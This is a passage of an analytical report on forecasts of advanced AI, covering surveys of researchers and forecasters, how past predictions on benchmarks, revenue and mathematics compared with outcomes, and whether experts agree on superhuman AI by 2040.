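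Economists, on average, gave a 61.4% chance of moderate or rapid progress. Even the moderate scenario includes AI that can do almost all freelance software jobs that take an experienced person five days. Yet the median respondent in every group expected the economy to grow by only 2.5% a year, compared with typical official and private forecasts of 1.7% to 2%.

Most of the experts' disagreement about long-run economic outcomes came from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, not about how soon it would arrive. Three invented economists show how this can happen. All of them expect 2% growth without rapid AI progress:

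| Economist | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if it happens | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 3.5% | 2.15% |
| B | 40% | 3.5% | 2.6% |
| C | 40% | 10% | 5.2% |

A and B disagree strongly about AI but make similar economic forecasts, while B and C agree about AI's progress but make very different economic forecasts. A modest growth forecast is therefore weak evidence of when someone expects superhuman AI.

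Even in the rapid scenario, the economists in the survey expected growth of only 3.5% by 2050, citing slow adoption, shortages of infrastructure, an ageing population and the gradual effects of earlier technologies. They also expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55%, and the richest tenth of households to own 80% of all wealth. These are large changes, but each has a historical parallel.

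The main objection to forecasts of slower progress is that earlier technologies couldn't do research. Karger and colleagues discuss economic models in which AI automates both production and research, causing growth to keep accelerating. In an earlier interview with Patel, Erdil then thought AGI was decades away, but he expected it to make the economy double in size every year or two, compared with about every 20 years at 3.5% growth.

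## How earlier AI forecasts turned out

Forecasts for 2040 cannot be checked yet, but many shorter-term ones can. Most numerical forecasts of AI's abilities underestimated the pace of progress, while several famous predictions overestimated it.

### Eighteen months of underestimates

In October 2026, Todd compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what had happened. He included his own forecasts, some of which he made as a member of the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel.

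| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
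| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| GDP and employment | Most forecasters: no large effect yet | No large effect yet |

Todd expected more progress on the first two measures than most panellists did, so the typical forecast was even further off. He blames two mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the fast trend and the older, slower one. He also thought of benchmark gains as additive when they were closer to multiplicative. If a score doubles from 2% to 4% in a few months, the comparable later step is from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%.

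Revenue surprised even people who expected very fast progress. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred in most other respects, but it projected that its leading company would earn $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd's own prediction of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may be too high. He suggests that people would have forecast well by taking what AI company heads predicted within six months and expecting it in six to 18 months.

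The panel's forecasts for METR's time horizon were lower than METR's published trend implied. When the Forecasting Research Institute opened its survey on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR had estimated in January that the 50% horizon was doubling every 131 days. If the 80% horizon grew at that rate, it would reach about 5.8 hours by 31 December. METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, three days before the survey closed.

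Some of the misses look larger in percentages than they were. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the section had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, while the previous best models had solved one each and three different problems between them. The median forecast was therefore about two solved problems in 2026 and three more by the end of 2030.

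### Forecasts from 2022 and early 2025

Todd's review covers one fast stretch, but forecasters had made the same kind of error before it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores a 2022 tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters predicted developments in AI, climate technology and weapons. By September 2025 the institute knew the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions. These are the probabilities each group had given to what AI went on to achieve:

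| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These forecasters underestimated some technologies but overestimated others. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. Across all the resolved questions, individual forecasters were no more accurate than a formula that extended the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but not clearly more accurate than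 the formula.

Another group did considerably better on AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* evaluates forecasts that 421 people made for the end of 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. They were almost as close on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research problems. They overestimated the score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test (88% forecast, 80.9% actual), and underestimated it on Cybench, a cybersecurity test (62% forecast, 82% actual).

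Most respondents had come to the survey through the newsletter and social media posts of AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030. They also had some luck with timing. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 (Dean and Lifland, *AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025). The announcement raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, which made a score of 40% much easier to predict.

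Even this group badly underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion a year, but the figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting point of $4.7 billion, which explains only part of the error. Tripling the correct figure of about $6.4 billion, at the high end of the growth many respondents assumed, gives only $19.2 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

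### The mathematics forecasts

Forecasters were furthest off about mathematics. According to Todd, the median respondent to the December 2024 survey behind AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* expected AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems in about 2054. That was later than the previous round's estimate. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* gives the 2023 estimate as 27 years, or 2050.

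AI solved the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow in September 2026 and proved the Riemann hypothesis in November. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) lists both among the year's results that relied on substantial help from AI.

| Forecaster | What had to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a long-standing problem such as a Millennium problem | Even odds by about 2054 |
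| LEAP experts, 2025 | AI solves or substantially helps to solve a Millennium problem | 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040 |
| Dan Mayland, superforecaster | The same | 2% by 2027, 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040 |
| Todd | AI solves a Millennium problem | 7% by December 2027 |
| Demis Hassabis, early 2025 | Google DeepMind solves a Millennium problem | Perhaps a year and a half away |

Expertise in mathematics didn't make forecasts much more accurate. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) reports that a month before the Riemann proof, Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, estimated that people and AI would find one together in about 2050. The mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's AI, Claude, took about six weeks to find the proof.

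Hassabis came closest, although he was talking about his own company and others reached the result first. Mayland, who also works on the LEAP project, gave Hassabis's remark more weight than anything else. He describes having to decide whether it was hype in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Mayland's forecast of 40% for 2030 was about double the panel's median. Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, also foresaw the progress in mathematics in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

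The researchers differed less from someone like Todd than the date of 2054 suggests. If the chance of a solution were the same every year and the total chance reached 50% in 2054, it would be about 7% by December 2027. Todd gave the same probability, an estimate he calls "woefully off".

The LEAP forecast is hard to score because its question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, accepts the solution. The institute waits at least two years after publication and requires general acceptance among mathematicians, so it can't accept the Riemann proof before late 2028. Its decision on the Poincaré conjecture, the only Millennium problem solved before 2026, came seven years after publication. A similar delay would push acceptance of the Riemann proof to about 2033, and forecasters who gave AI little chance by 2030 would score well even though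 the event they thought unlikely had already happened. Mayland gave only a 2% chance for 2027 because of the two-year rule, and thinks the rules may also explain the panel's low figure for 2030. The AI Impacts milestone, as VentureBeat describes it, had no waiting period, so its forecast date is more clearly wrong.

The Metaculus question *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) is stricter still, since the AI must work independently and a peer-reviewed journal must publish the result. In mid-2026, its 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035. The Riemann proof may not qualify even after publication, because Alpöge also worked on it.

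### Predictions that came too early

In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. The number of radiologists in the United States grew from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, according to figures collected by AI Forecast Ledger, and there is still a shortage. The ledger grades Hinton on whether AI displaced radiologists, which is a fair test of his advice but doesn't show how well AI reads scans compared with a radiologist.

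*Introducing LEAP* quotes Elon Musk as writing in December 2024 that it was "increasingly likely" that AI would surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. This prediction failed, but it was more cautious than the usual summary of it. He gave no probability, so nobody can tell how wrong he was. In the same post, he predicted with near certainty that AI would be smarter than all humans combined by 2030, which will be much easier to judge.

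By September 2026 the ledger listed five predictions as settled, four of them as missed. Two of the misses were Hinton's and Musk's. The others were Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. These results suggest that people expect too much of AI, the opposite of what Todd's review suggests.

Their conclusions are opposite because they cover different claims. The ledger collects "the loudest public predictions", and early dates attract more attention than late ones. Suppose 90 people predict that AI will reach some milestone in 2032, 10 predict 2026, and it happens in 2028. If newspapers quote only the 10, a list of famous predictions will make forecasters look two years too early, even though the group's median prediction was four years too late.

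The scoring method widens the gap. A prediction that AI will do something by 2025 can be wrong only by being too early, and the ledger counts a one-year delay the same as a thirty-year delay. By October 2026 AI was writing most of Google DeepMind's production code, so Amodei's prediction looks premature for leading AI companies but not baseless. It would score much better under Todd's rule of thumb, which allows extra time.

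The only correct forecast in the ledger was Eliezer Yudkowsky's. He bet the AI researcher Paul Christiano that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had given that outcome a 2.3% chance. The ledger does not list the many people who thought Yudkowsky would lose.

A different set of claims gives a result in between. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review, grades its own predictions for the following year and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses since 2018. Whether that 48% hit rate is good depends on how confident the predictions were. Someone who gives five events a 20% chance each and sees one happen is perfectly calibrated, with the same one-in-five record as the ledger, but Hinton and Musk sounded far more certain than 20%.

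Older studies mostly looked at whether AI researchers had a history of overpromising. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of human-level AI and found that more than a third put it 15 to 25 years away, no matter when the forecaster was writing. Muehlhauser (2016) reviewed past forecasts to see whether people should discount new ones because of "repeated over-hype". The record since then is more mixed. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the 32 milestones in the 2016 AI Impacts survey with events six years later and judged the researchers' expectations "just right". Researchers in the same series of surveys were less accurate after that, missing the mathematics results by almost three decades.

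### What the record can show about 2040

How much to correct forecasts of superhuman AI for past errors depends on whether superhuman AI is more like a benchmark or more like a change in the economy. Todd expected FrontierMath scores to take more than four years to reach a level they reached in about 13 months, roughly a quarter of the time. The LEAP experts' median date for AGI, if it arrives this century, was 2050, which was 24 years away when they gave it. A quarter of that is six years, which would bring the date forward to 2032. But most forecasters were about right on employment and GDP, and a correction based on those forecasts would leave the date at 2050.

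The number of misses also overstates the evidence against the forecasters. All four AI outcomes in the 2022 tournament depended on the same advances in language models, so a forecaster who underestimated those advances would get all four wrong. The superforecasters' probabilities imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening if the outcomes were independent, but 2.3%, or about 1 in 43, if they were as closely linked as possible. The superforecasters still did badly, but they may have made one large mistake instead of four. The same caution applies to Todd's review, because several of the benchmarks rose for related reasons during the same 18 months.

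In the survey of 421 forecasters, those who expected HLMI by 2030 were only slightly less accurate about benchmarks than everyone else. Epoch AI explains that someone can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still expect HLMI late, because they think the scores reveal little about real work. How much the scores reveal is an important part of the disagreement between Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil. The problems on RE-Bench, for example, give an AI quick feedback and one thing to do at a time, while AI research involves many tasks at once and millions of lines of code.

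In the 2023 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and a 50% chance that AI would solve a Millennium-type mathematics problem by 2050. They expected machines to outdo people at every task slightly before machines could solve one of these problems. AI has instead solved two of them while still failing at ordinary parts of a researcher's job. HLMI requires AI to master even the hardest task, and these problems were evidently not the hardest. Solving them early is therefore much weaker evidence that HLMI is close than the researchers would have thought in 2023. But it does cast doubt on their other late dates, because they misjudged which tasks would be hard.

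The LEAP experts' answers imply about a 22% chance of AGI by the end of 2040, or odds of 22 to 78. How much the recent underestimates might change that forecast depends on how much more likely such large errors are if AGI is coming by then than if it isn't. If they are twice as likely, the odds become 44 to 78, or a 36% chance. If they are four times as likely, the chance is 53%, and if they are equally likely, it stays at 22%. Doubling the odds seems easier to defend than quadrupling them, given how many sceptics also expected benchmark scores to rise quickly. Even doubling may be too much, because the experts answered in spring 2026 and had already seen many of the surprises. Only what they learned afterwards, including the mathematics results, should change the forecast.

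Past scores also don't show whose long-range forecasts to trust. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of existential risk by 2100. Those estimates are long-range judgements by people whose short-range accuracy is known, though they are not dates for superhuman AI. AI forecasters now match the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, but Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, considers it still unknown how quickly they get worse as questions become less ordinary.

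The tournament will provide a more direct test in 2030. One question asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts' view by nine to one. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters' view by only 99 to 91, which will give hardly anyone a reason to change their mind about 2040.

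## Whether experts agree on superhuman AI by 2040

Some news reports say experts broadly agree on a date. According to the summary line of Live Science's *AGI could now arrive as early as 2026*, predictions of AGI "vary wildly but scientists generally say it will come before 2040". Live Science took this from Cem Dilmegani of the research firm AIMultiple, who had collected about 8,600 predictions from surveys, forecasting sites and well-known individuals.

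The article's figures don't support its summary line. Further down, it gives a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence "at some point between 2040 and 2061". If the chance first reaches 50% in 2040 or later, it is below 50% before 2040.

### How 2047 became 2040

The most recent survey in the collection was the 2023 AI Impacts survey, in which 2,778 researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047. As of May 2025, Dilmegani's *When Will AGI/Singularity Happen?* stated that HLMI "is estimated to occur until 2040", which gives the wrong year and omits the probability. Live Science, working from a version of that article updated in February, wrote that the survey "suggested AGI will be achieved by 2040 at the latest". This wording presents arrival by 2040 as certain, whereas the 2023 answers imply a chance of about 38%.

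The wrong year also caused a second error in the summary line, the claim that the new analysis cut 20 years from earlier predictions. The correct reduction is about 13 years, because researchers had typically predicted about 2060 before large language models took off.

By November 2026, Dilmegani had corrected the survey's date in *AGI/Singularity* to 2047 and the range for most surveys to 2047–2061. But the page's short answer to when AGI will arrive had moved the other way, from around 2040 to between the late 2020s and early 2030s. No survey of AI researchers on the page has a median that early. The new answer is closer to the dates from company heads and prediction markets. In August, for example, Kalshi traders gave OpenAI a 45% chance of achieving AGI by 2030.

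### Who made the 8,600 predictions

The exact total in May 2025 was 8,590, made up of 5,288 survey respondents, 3,290 participants on the forecasting site Metaculus and 12 named people.

Anyone can join Metaculus, so 38% of the predictions came from people who may not be scientists or AI experts. Dilmegani reached 3,290 by adding up the participants in four questions, so someone who answered all four was counted four times.

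The survey respondents are less varied than the number of surveys suggests. Three rounds of the AI Impacts survey account for 3,868 of the respondents, or 73%. Some of the 296 researchers in a separate 2019 survey had also answered the 2016 AI Impacts round.

Eight of the 12 named people gave dates no later than 2035, and six of those eight ran or invested in companies that would benefit from excitement about AI. Another of the 12, Patrick Winston, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory, suggested 2040 but stressed how hard the date was to estimate. Winston died in 2019, and his prediction was still on the list in November 2026.

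The number in the title of AIMultiple's *When will singularity happen?* has grown with each version. It was 1,700 expert opinions in 2024 and is now 10,000 predictions. A bigger total makes the average look more reliable, but the average isn't more reliable if the added predictions are about different things.

### Old surveys and different milestones

These are the surveys in the collection that asked for a date:

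| Year asked | Respondents | Milestone | Result, as Dilmegani gave it in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 21 | AGI | Around 2050 |
| 2012–13 | 170 | Most professions, as well as an ordinary person | Even odds between 2040 and 2050 |
| 2016 | 352 | HLMI | Even odds by 2060 |
| 2018 | 165 | 99% of paid tasks, as well as an average person | Even odds by 2068 |
| 2019 | 296 | 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median worker | Even odds by 2060 |
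| 2019 | 32 | AGI or "singularity" | 45% said before 2060, 34% later, 21% never |
| 2022 | 738 | HLMI | Even odds by 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | HLMI | 2040 (should be even odds by 2047) |

With the last date corrected, no survey in the table puts the date of even odds before 2040. All but the 2023 survey predate the release of ChatGPT, so they are poor evidence of what experts think today. Live Science's claim that AGI is "a matter of when, not if" doesn't fit the table well, since about one in five respondents to the smallest 2019 survey said it would never happen.

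The milestones in these surveys range from matching an ordinary person in most jobs to beating every worker at every task, so an average across the surveys is not a forecast of any particular event. Live Science adds to the confusion by defining AGI as a system "with superhuman intelligence", which most of these surveys did not cover.

The 2012–13 survey, by Müller and Bostrom, used one of the easiest milestones to reach. Dilmegani counts 550 participants, but that is roughly how many people were invited, and only 170 answered. The median respondent gave the milestone a 50% chance of being reached by some year between 2040 and 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. Asked separately about superintelligence, respondents gave it a 75% chance of following within 30 years.

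Müller and Bostrom's paper came out in 2016 and appeared again in August 2025 in the online archive where AI researchers post most of their new work. The experts gave their forecasts in about 2013, when they expected human-level AI in 27 to 37 years, or from about 2040 to 2050. A reader who went by the posting date would think experts in 2025 expected it in 15 to 25 years. Since the range also begins in 2040, the paper could easily be mistaken for new support for Live Science's claim.

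### "As soon as next year"

In November 2026, the defence news site Defense One published Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026) under a headline that attributed to experts the statement that "superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year". That would be 2027, more than a decade before 2040.

Several well-known forecasters had published odds in the ten days before. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Paul Christiano, who lost the Mathematical Olympiad bet to Eliezer Yudkowsky, now heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on OpenAI's board. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarises his view as a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. Both forecasts assume that nobody slows AI development. Mowshowitz also thought superintelligence in 2027 was a real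 possibility, but worried that some people had begun to treat it as the expected outcome.

So at least some experts do say what the headline reports, although Christiano's odds mean he thinks it is twice as likely not to happen within the year as to happen. "May arrive as soon as" is true whether the chance is 5% or 65%. It would even have fairly described the 2023 AI Impacts survey, whose respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027. The Defense One headline and a median of 2047 can describe the same opinions, because the headline refers to the early end of the range and the median to the middle.

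The headline also left out how recently some of these views had changed. In January, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Daniel Kokotajlo was moving his dates later. On 30 September, he told a US Senate subcommittee that he guessed there was an "about 50% chance by end of 2028" that AI companies would automate their whole research process (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). Six weeks later, he and his colleagues thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027.

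### What Metaculus forecasters expect

Journalists like the Metaculus forecast because it changes every day and shows a single date. In November 2026, the forecast for *When will the first general AI system be devised* was 15 April 2030, from about 1,900 people.

To count, a single AI system must meet four conditions. According to a mirror of the question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, the first is a two-hour Turing test in which people and the AI can exchange text, images and audio. Judges are told to ask difficult questions, and the AI must pass reliably. The other three are answering exam questions in many subjects, solving programming problems like those in job interviews, and controlling a robot well enough to assemble a complicated model car from instructions. Someone must also announce the system publicly.

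None of this requires the AI to outperform people at nearly all cognitive work, so the 2030 date is for a broadly capable AI, not necessarily a superhuman one.

The median forecast date on Metaculus has moved a great deal. It was about 50 years away in 2020 and five years away in early 2025, when it stood at April 2030. By late October 2025 it had moved to June 2033, according to a Metaculus page by Anthony (2020). It was still 2033 in August 2026, but by November it had returned to April 2030.

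In October 2025, the middle half of the forecast ran from October 2028 to June 2045, which implies about a two-thirds chance by the end of 2040. The last time the median was April 2030, forecasters gave a 75% chance by April 2038. If the spread is similar now, the chance by the end of 2040 is about 80%.

### AI safety leaders and other kinds of expert

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of people who work on risks to humanity's survival, asked attendees when they expected AGI. They defined it as AI that can fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than people. As in the AI Impacts surveys, the question was about feasibility, not adoption. Among the 59 attendees who agreed to have their answers published, the median year for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033. All of them named a year between 2027 and 2045,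 and 73% named 2035 or earlier.

This milestone is close to full automation of labour, for which the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave a median of 2116. It is easier to reach because it covers 90% of jobs rather than every occupation, and the researchers surveyed in 2023 answered more than two years earlier, but neither difference seems enough to explain a gap of 83 years.

The choice of people probably matters more. Someone who thinks AGI is a century away is unlikely to build a career on its dangers or be invited to such a meeting. The attendees also read one another's work and know many of the same people. Their answers are good evidence of what leaders in AI safety believe, but weak evidence about experts in general.

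National security specialists are another group that headlines could call experts. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, surveyed 111 of them, including officials, military officers and academics, for its *AI and the Future of National Security*. In *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, an IST staff member says that most respondents expect AGI-like systems "within a few very short years", with superintelligence soon after. They may know a great deal about how governments would respond to AGI, but that doesn't make them good judges of when it will arrive.

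Instead of looking for the right experts, 80,000 Hours compares the dates by which five groups expected a 25% chance of AGI:

| Group | When they answered | 25% chance by | Main weakness, according to 80,000 Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company leaders | January 2025 | 2026 | Incentives to hype and a history of optimism |
| Metaculus forecasters | January 2025 | 2027 | Unusually interested in AI |
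| Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters | 2023 | About 2029 | Selected for thinking AI is important |
| Published AI researchers | 2023 | About 2032 | Inconsistent answers and no forecasting expertise |
| Superforecasters in a 2022 tournament | 2022 | About 2047 | Less knowledge of AI, and answered before ChatGPT |

The review gives an example of how wrong the researchers could be. In 2022 they thought AI would not be able to write simple Python code until about 2027. In 2023 they moved this to 2025, though AI could arguably do it already.

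Metaculus, Samotsvety and the superforecasters all used the Metaculus definition, so definitions can't explain the 18-year gap between Samotsvety and the superforecasters. Part of the gap comes from when each group answered. In 2022 Samotsvety gave AGI a 32% chance by about 2042, which is much closer to the superforecasters' view than its 2023 forecast was. By January 2026, according to Dilmegani, eight Samotsvety forecasters together gave a 50% chance by 2041 and a 90% chance by 2164.

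80,000 Hours concludes that expert opinion can neither rule out AGI before 2030 nor establish that it is coming. The five rows of its table show that a writer can find a group of experts to support almost any date.

### The main forecasts side by side

Figures marked "derived" are calculations from the published dates and probabilities, not numbers the forecasters gave. Rows with only a short-term probability show a minimum, since the chance by 2040 can't be lower than the chance by 2027.

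| Who | When asked | Milestone | Condition | Median year | Chance by the end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, AI Impacts survey | October 2023 | Full automation of labour | None stated | 2116 | 12% (derived) |
| Experts on the LEAP panel | April–May 2026 | AGI, once most of the panel agrees that it exists | The year assumes arrival before 2100 | 2050 | 22%, without the condition (derived) |
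| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | 2022 | Metaculus definition of general AI | None stated | After 2047 | Below 25% (derived) |
| AI researchers, AI Impacts survey | October 2023 | HLMI | No major disruption to science | 2047 | 38% (derived) |
| Müller and Bostrom's respondents | 2012–13 | Most professions, as well as an ordinary person | No major disruption to science | 2040–2050 | 50% or less (derived) |
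| Samotsvety | January 2026 | AGI | None stated | 2041 | Just under 50% (derived) |
| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | None stated | 2040 | About 50% (derived) |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | More than 90% of jobs | None stated | 2033 | About 80% (derived) |
| Metaculus forecasters | November 2026 | General AI, with robotics | Public announcement | April 2030 | About 80% (derived) |
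| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | No slowdown | None given | At least 33% (derived) |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | TED-AI | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Varies by forecaster | At least 35–65% (derived) |
| Shane Legg | November 2026 | "Minimal AGI" | None stated | Before 2028 | At least 65% (derived) |
| Demis Hassabis | October 2026 | AGI | None stated | 2028–2029, not stated as a median | None given |

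The figure for the safety leaders is the roughest. It comes from extending a lognormal curve fitted through their median answers of 2030 for a 25% chance and 2033 for a 50% chance.

People who made forecasts before 2024 would probably predict earlier dates today. Todd found that most groups underestimated recent progress, superforecasters most of all. But the newer forecasts in the table aren't always the earlier ones. The LEAP experts answered in spring 2026 and still gave a lower chance by 2040 than AI researchers had given HLMI in 2023.

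### Where the differences come from

Some pairs of forecasts differ mainly in one respect, which gives a rough idea of how much each one matters:

| What changes | Forecasts compared | Chance by the end of 2040 (all derived) |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone | Full automation and HLMI, 2023 AI Impacts survey | 12% and 38% |
| People | LEAP experts and AI safety leaders, early 2026 | 22% and about 80% |
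| Date of asking | Metaculus in October 2025 and November 2026 | About 66% and about 80% |
| Condition | LEAP experts, without and with the assumption that AGI arrives this century | 22% and 27% |

The comparison of milestones is the cleanest, because Grace and colleagues assigned people to the two questions at random. But the gap between the milestones depends on who answers. Some of the safety leaders said their dates would be earlier if the question excluded physical work, and one put the difference at only one to three years. Someone who expects AI to speed up research greatly may also expect it to solve robotics soon afterwards, and so give two very different milestones almost the same date. The gap for Metaculus forecasters is in between. In August 2026 they expected a weaker version of general AI in 2028 and the full version in 2033.

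Even people who use the word "superintelligence" may mean different events by it. Mowshowitz distinguishes between when a system exists, when it affects the physical world, and when people can no longer change the outcome. Christiano's forecast is about an AI's power to defeat a government, while TED-AI is about its ability to do jobs.

The largest difference in the table comes from who was asked. The milestones don't explain it, because the safety leaders' definition includes physical jobs and the LEAP definition excludes them, which should have made the safety leaders' dates later. The LEAP question also requires a commercial product and agreement among the panel, which would delay its date, but probably not by decades.

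Experts also differ widely within a single survey. According to Dilmegani, Asian respondents to the 2016 AI Impacts survey expected AGI (his term for HLMI) in 30 years, while North American respondents expected it in 74. A conference that drew mostly on one group could have reported a consensus that the other rejected.

In 2026, forecasts have depended more than usual on when people were asked. Metaculus's forecast moved by about three years in three months, and METR's report on Anthropic changed many people's minds at once. But groups that answered within months of each other still differ by more than any one group has moved this year, so asking everyone again tomorrow would not make the forecasts agree.

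The effect of a forecast's conditions is the hardest to measure. The LEAP panel's condition, that AGI arrives this century, changes the figure for 2040 by only about five percentage points, but a deliberate slowdown could change it far more. The AI Futures Project, whose members expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, also wants governments to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). If a forecaster gives superintelligence an 85% chance by 2040 without a slowdown, and a 30% chance that governments will delay it past 2040, the overall chance is 0.70 × 85%, or about 60%. Two people might therefore hold the same view of the technology but report 85% and 60%, because only the first figure assumes no slowdown.

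The four differences in the table can't be added up because they overlap and come from different groups. Still, much disagreement remains after allowing for milestones, dates and conditions. The LEAP experts and the safety leaders hold different beliefs, so the choice of people doesn't explain the disagreement away.

In the discussion Patel hosted, Erdil gave a probability of 20% and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. This is the clearest example of disagreement because both were talking about the same event at the same time. Individual researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey were much further apart.

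### What it would mean for experts to agree

A report that says experts agree on superhuman AI by 2040 could mean that they give the same date, that they all consider the chance too large to ignore, or that they expect it for the same reasons.

The forecasts do not show that experts agree on a date for superhuman AI. The medians range from before 2028 to 2116, and the chances by 2040 range from about 12% to about 80%. In the two largest expert surveys in the table, from AI Impacts and LEAP, most experts do not give better-than-even odds by 2040. Most of the safety leaders and Metaculus forecasters do, and both groups have an unusual interest in AI.

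The forecasts give much better support to the claim that the chance of superhuman AI by 2040 is too large to ignore. Even the lowest figure in the table is about one in eight, for a milestone that includes every physical job. 80,000 Hours compares the situation to boarding an aircraft. If 30% of experts said it would explode and 70% said it wouldn't, nobody would treat the lack of consensus as a reason to fly.

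The comparison is imperfect because a passenger can easily take another flight, while slowing AI could delay medical advances and other benefits. Many experts also think advanced AI would do more good than harm, whereas an explosion is certainly bad. A 12% chance could therefore justify research and emergency plans but not a halt to development. Erdil and Kokotajlo agree that even a 20% chance would justify a serious plan, but disagree about whether to pause development.

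The agreement is also between groups, not between all their members. The 12% is an average, and most of the individual answers were lower. More accurately, every large group of experts in the table, as a whole, gives superhuman AI by 2040 a substantial chance, although some members give it almost none.

There is little sign that experts base their forecasts on the same reasons. Live Science lists reasons why scientists supposedly believe AGI is certain, including growing computing power and the possibility of quantum computers. These arguments come from Dilmegani's page, which doesn't connect them to anything the survey respondents said.

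People who give early dates share some evidence, so their forecasts are less independent than they look. Lifland and colleagues name METR's report on Anthropic as the biggest influence on their November forecasts, and Mowshowitz describes many others changing their dates in response to it. Metaculus in turn lists the AI Futures Project's November update among the key factors in its own forecast. If METR overestimated the acceleration, several of these forecasts would be too early.

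Those who allow for late dates have a wider variety of reasons. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander lists several ways progress could take longer. Improving AI may get harder at the top of the human range, where there is less data to learn from. AI may not learn continuously or remember enough to do real jobs. A shortage of computing power around 2028 may also hold back research more than he expects. He allows for dates after 2045 partly because he may be "fundamentally wrong about everything".

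Forecasters can also arrive at similar dates for different reasons. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, which reflects doubts about whether software alone can produce an intelligence explosion. Samotsvety's median for AGI, a different milestone, is 2041 and combines eight people's forecasts. New evidence about automated research might change Erdil's date by years but hardly affect Samotsvety's.

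## How to state a forecast and its uncertainty to the public

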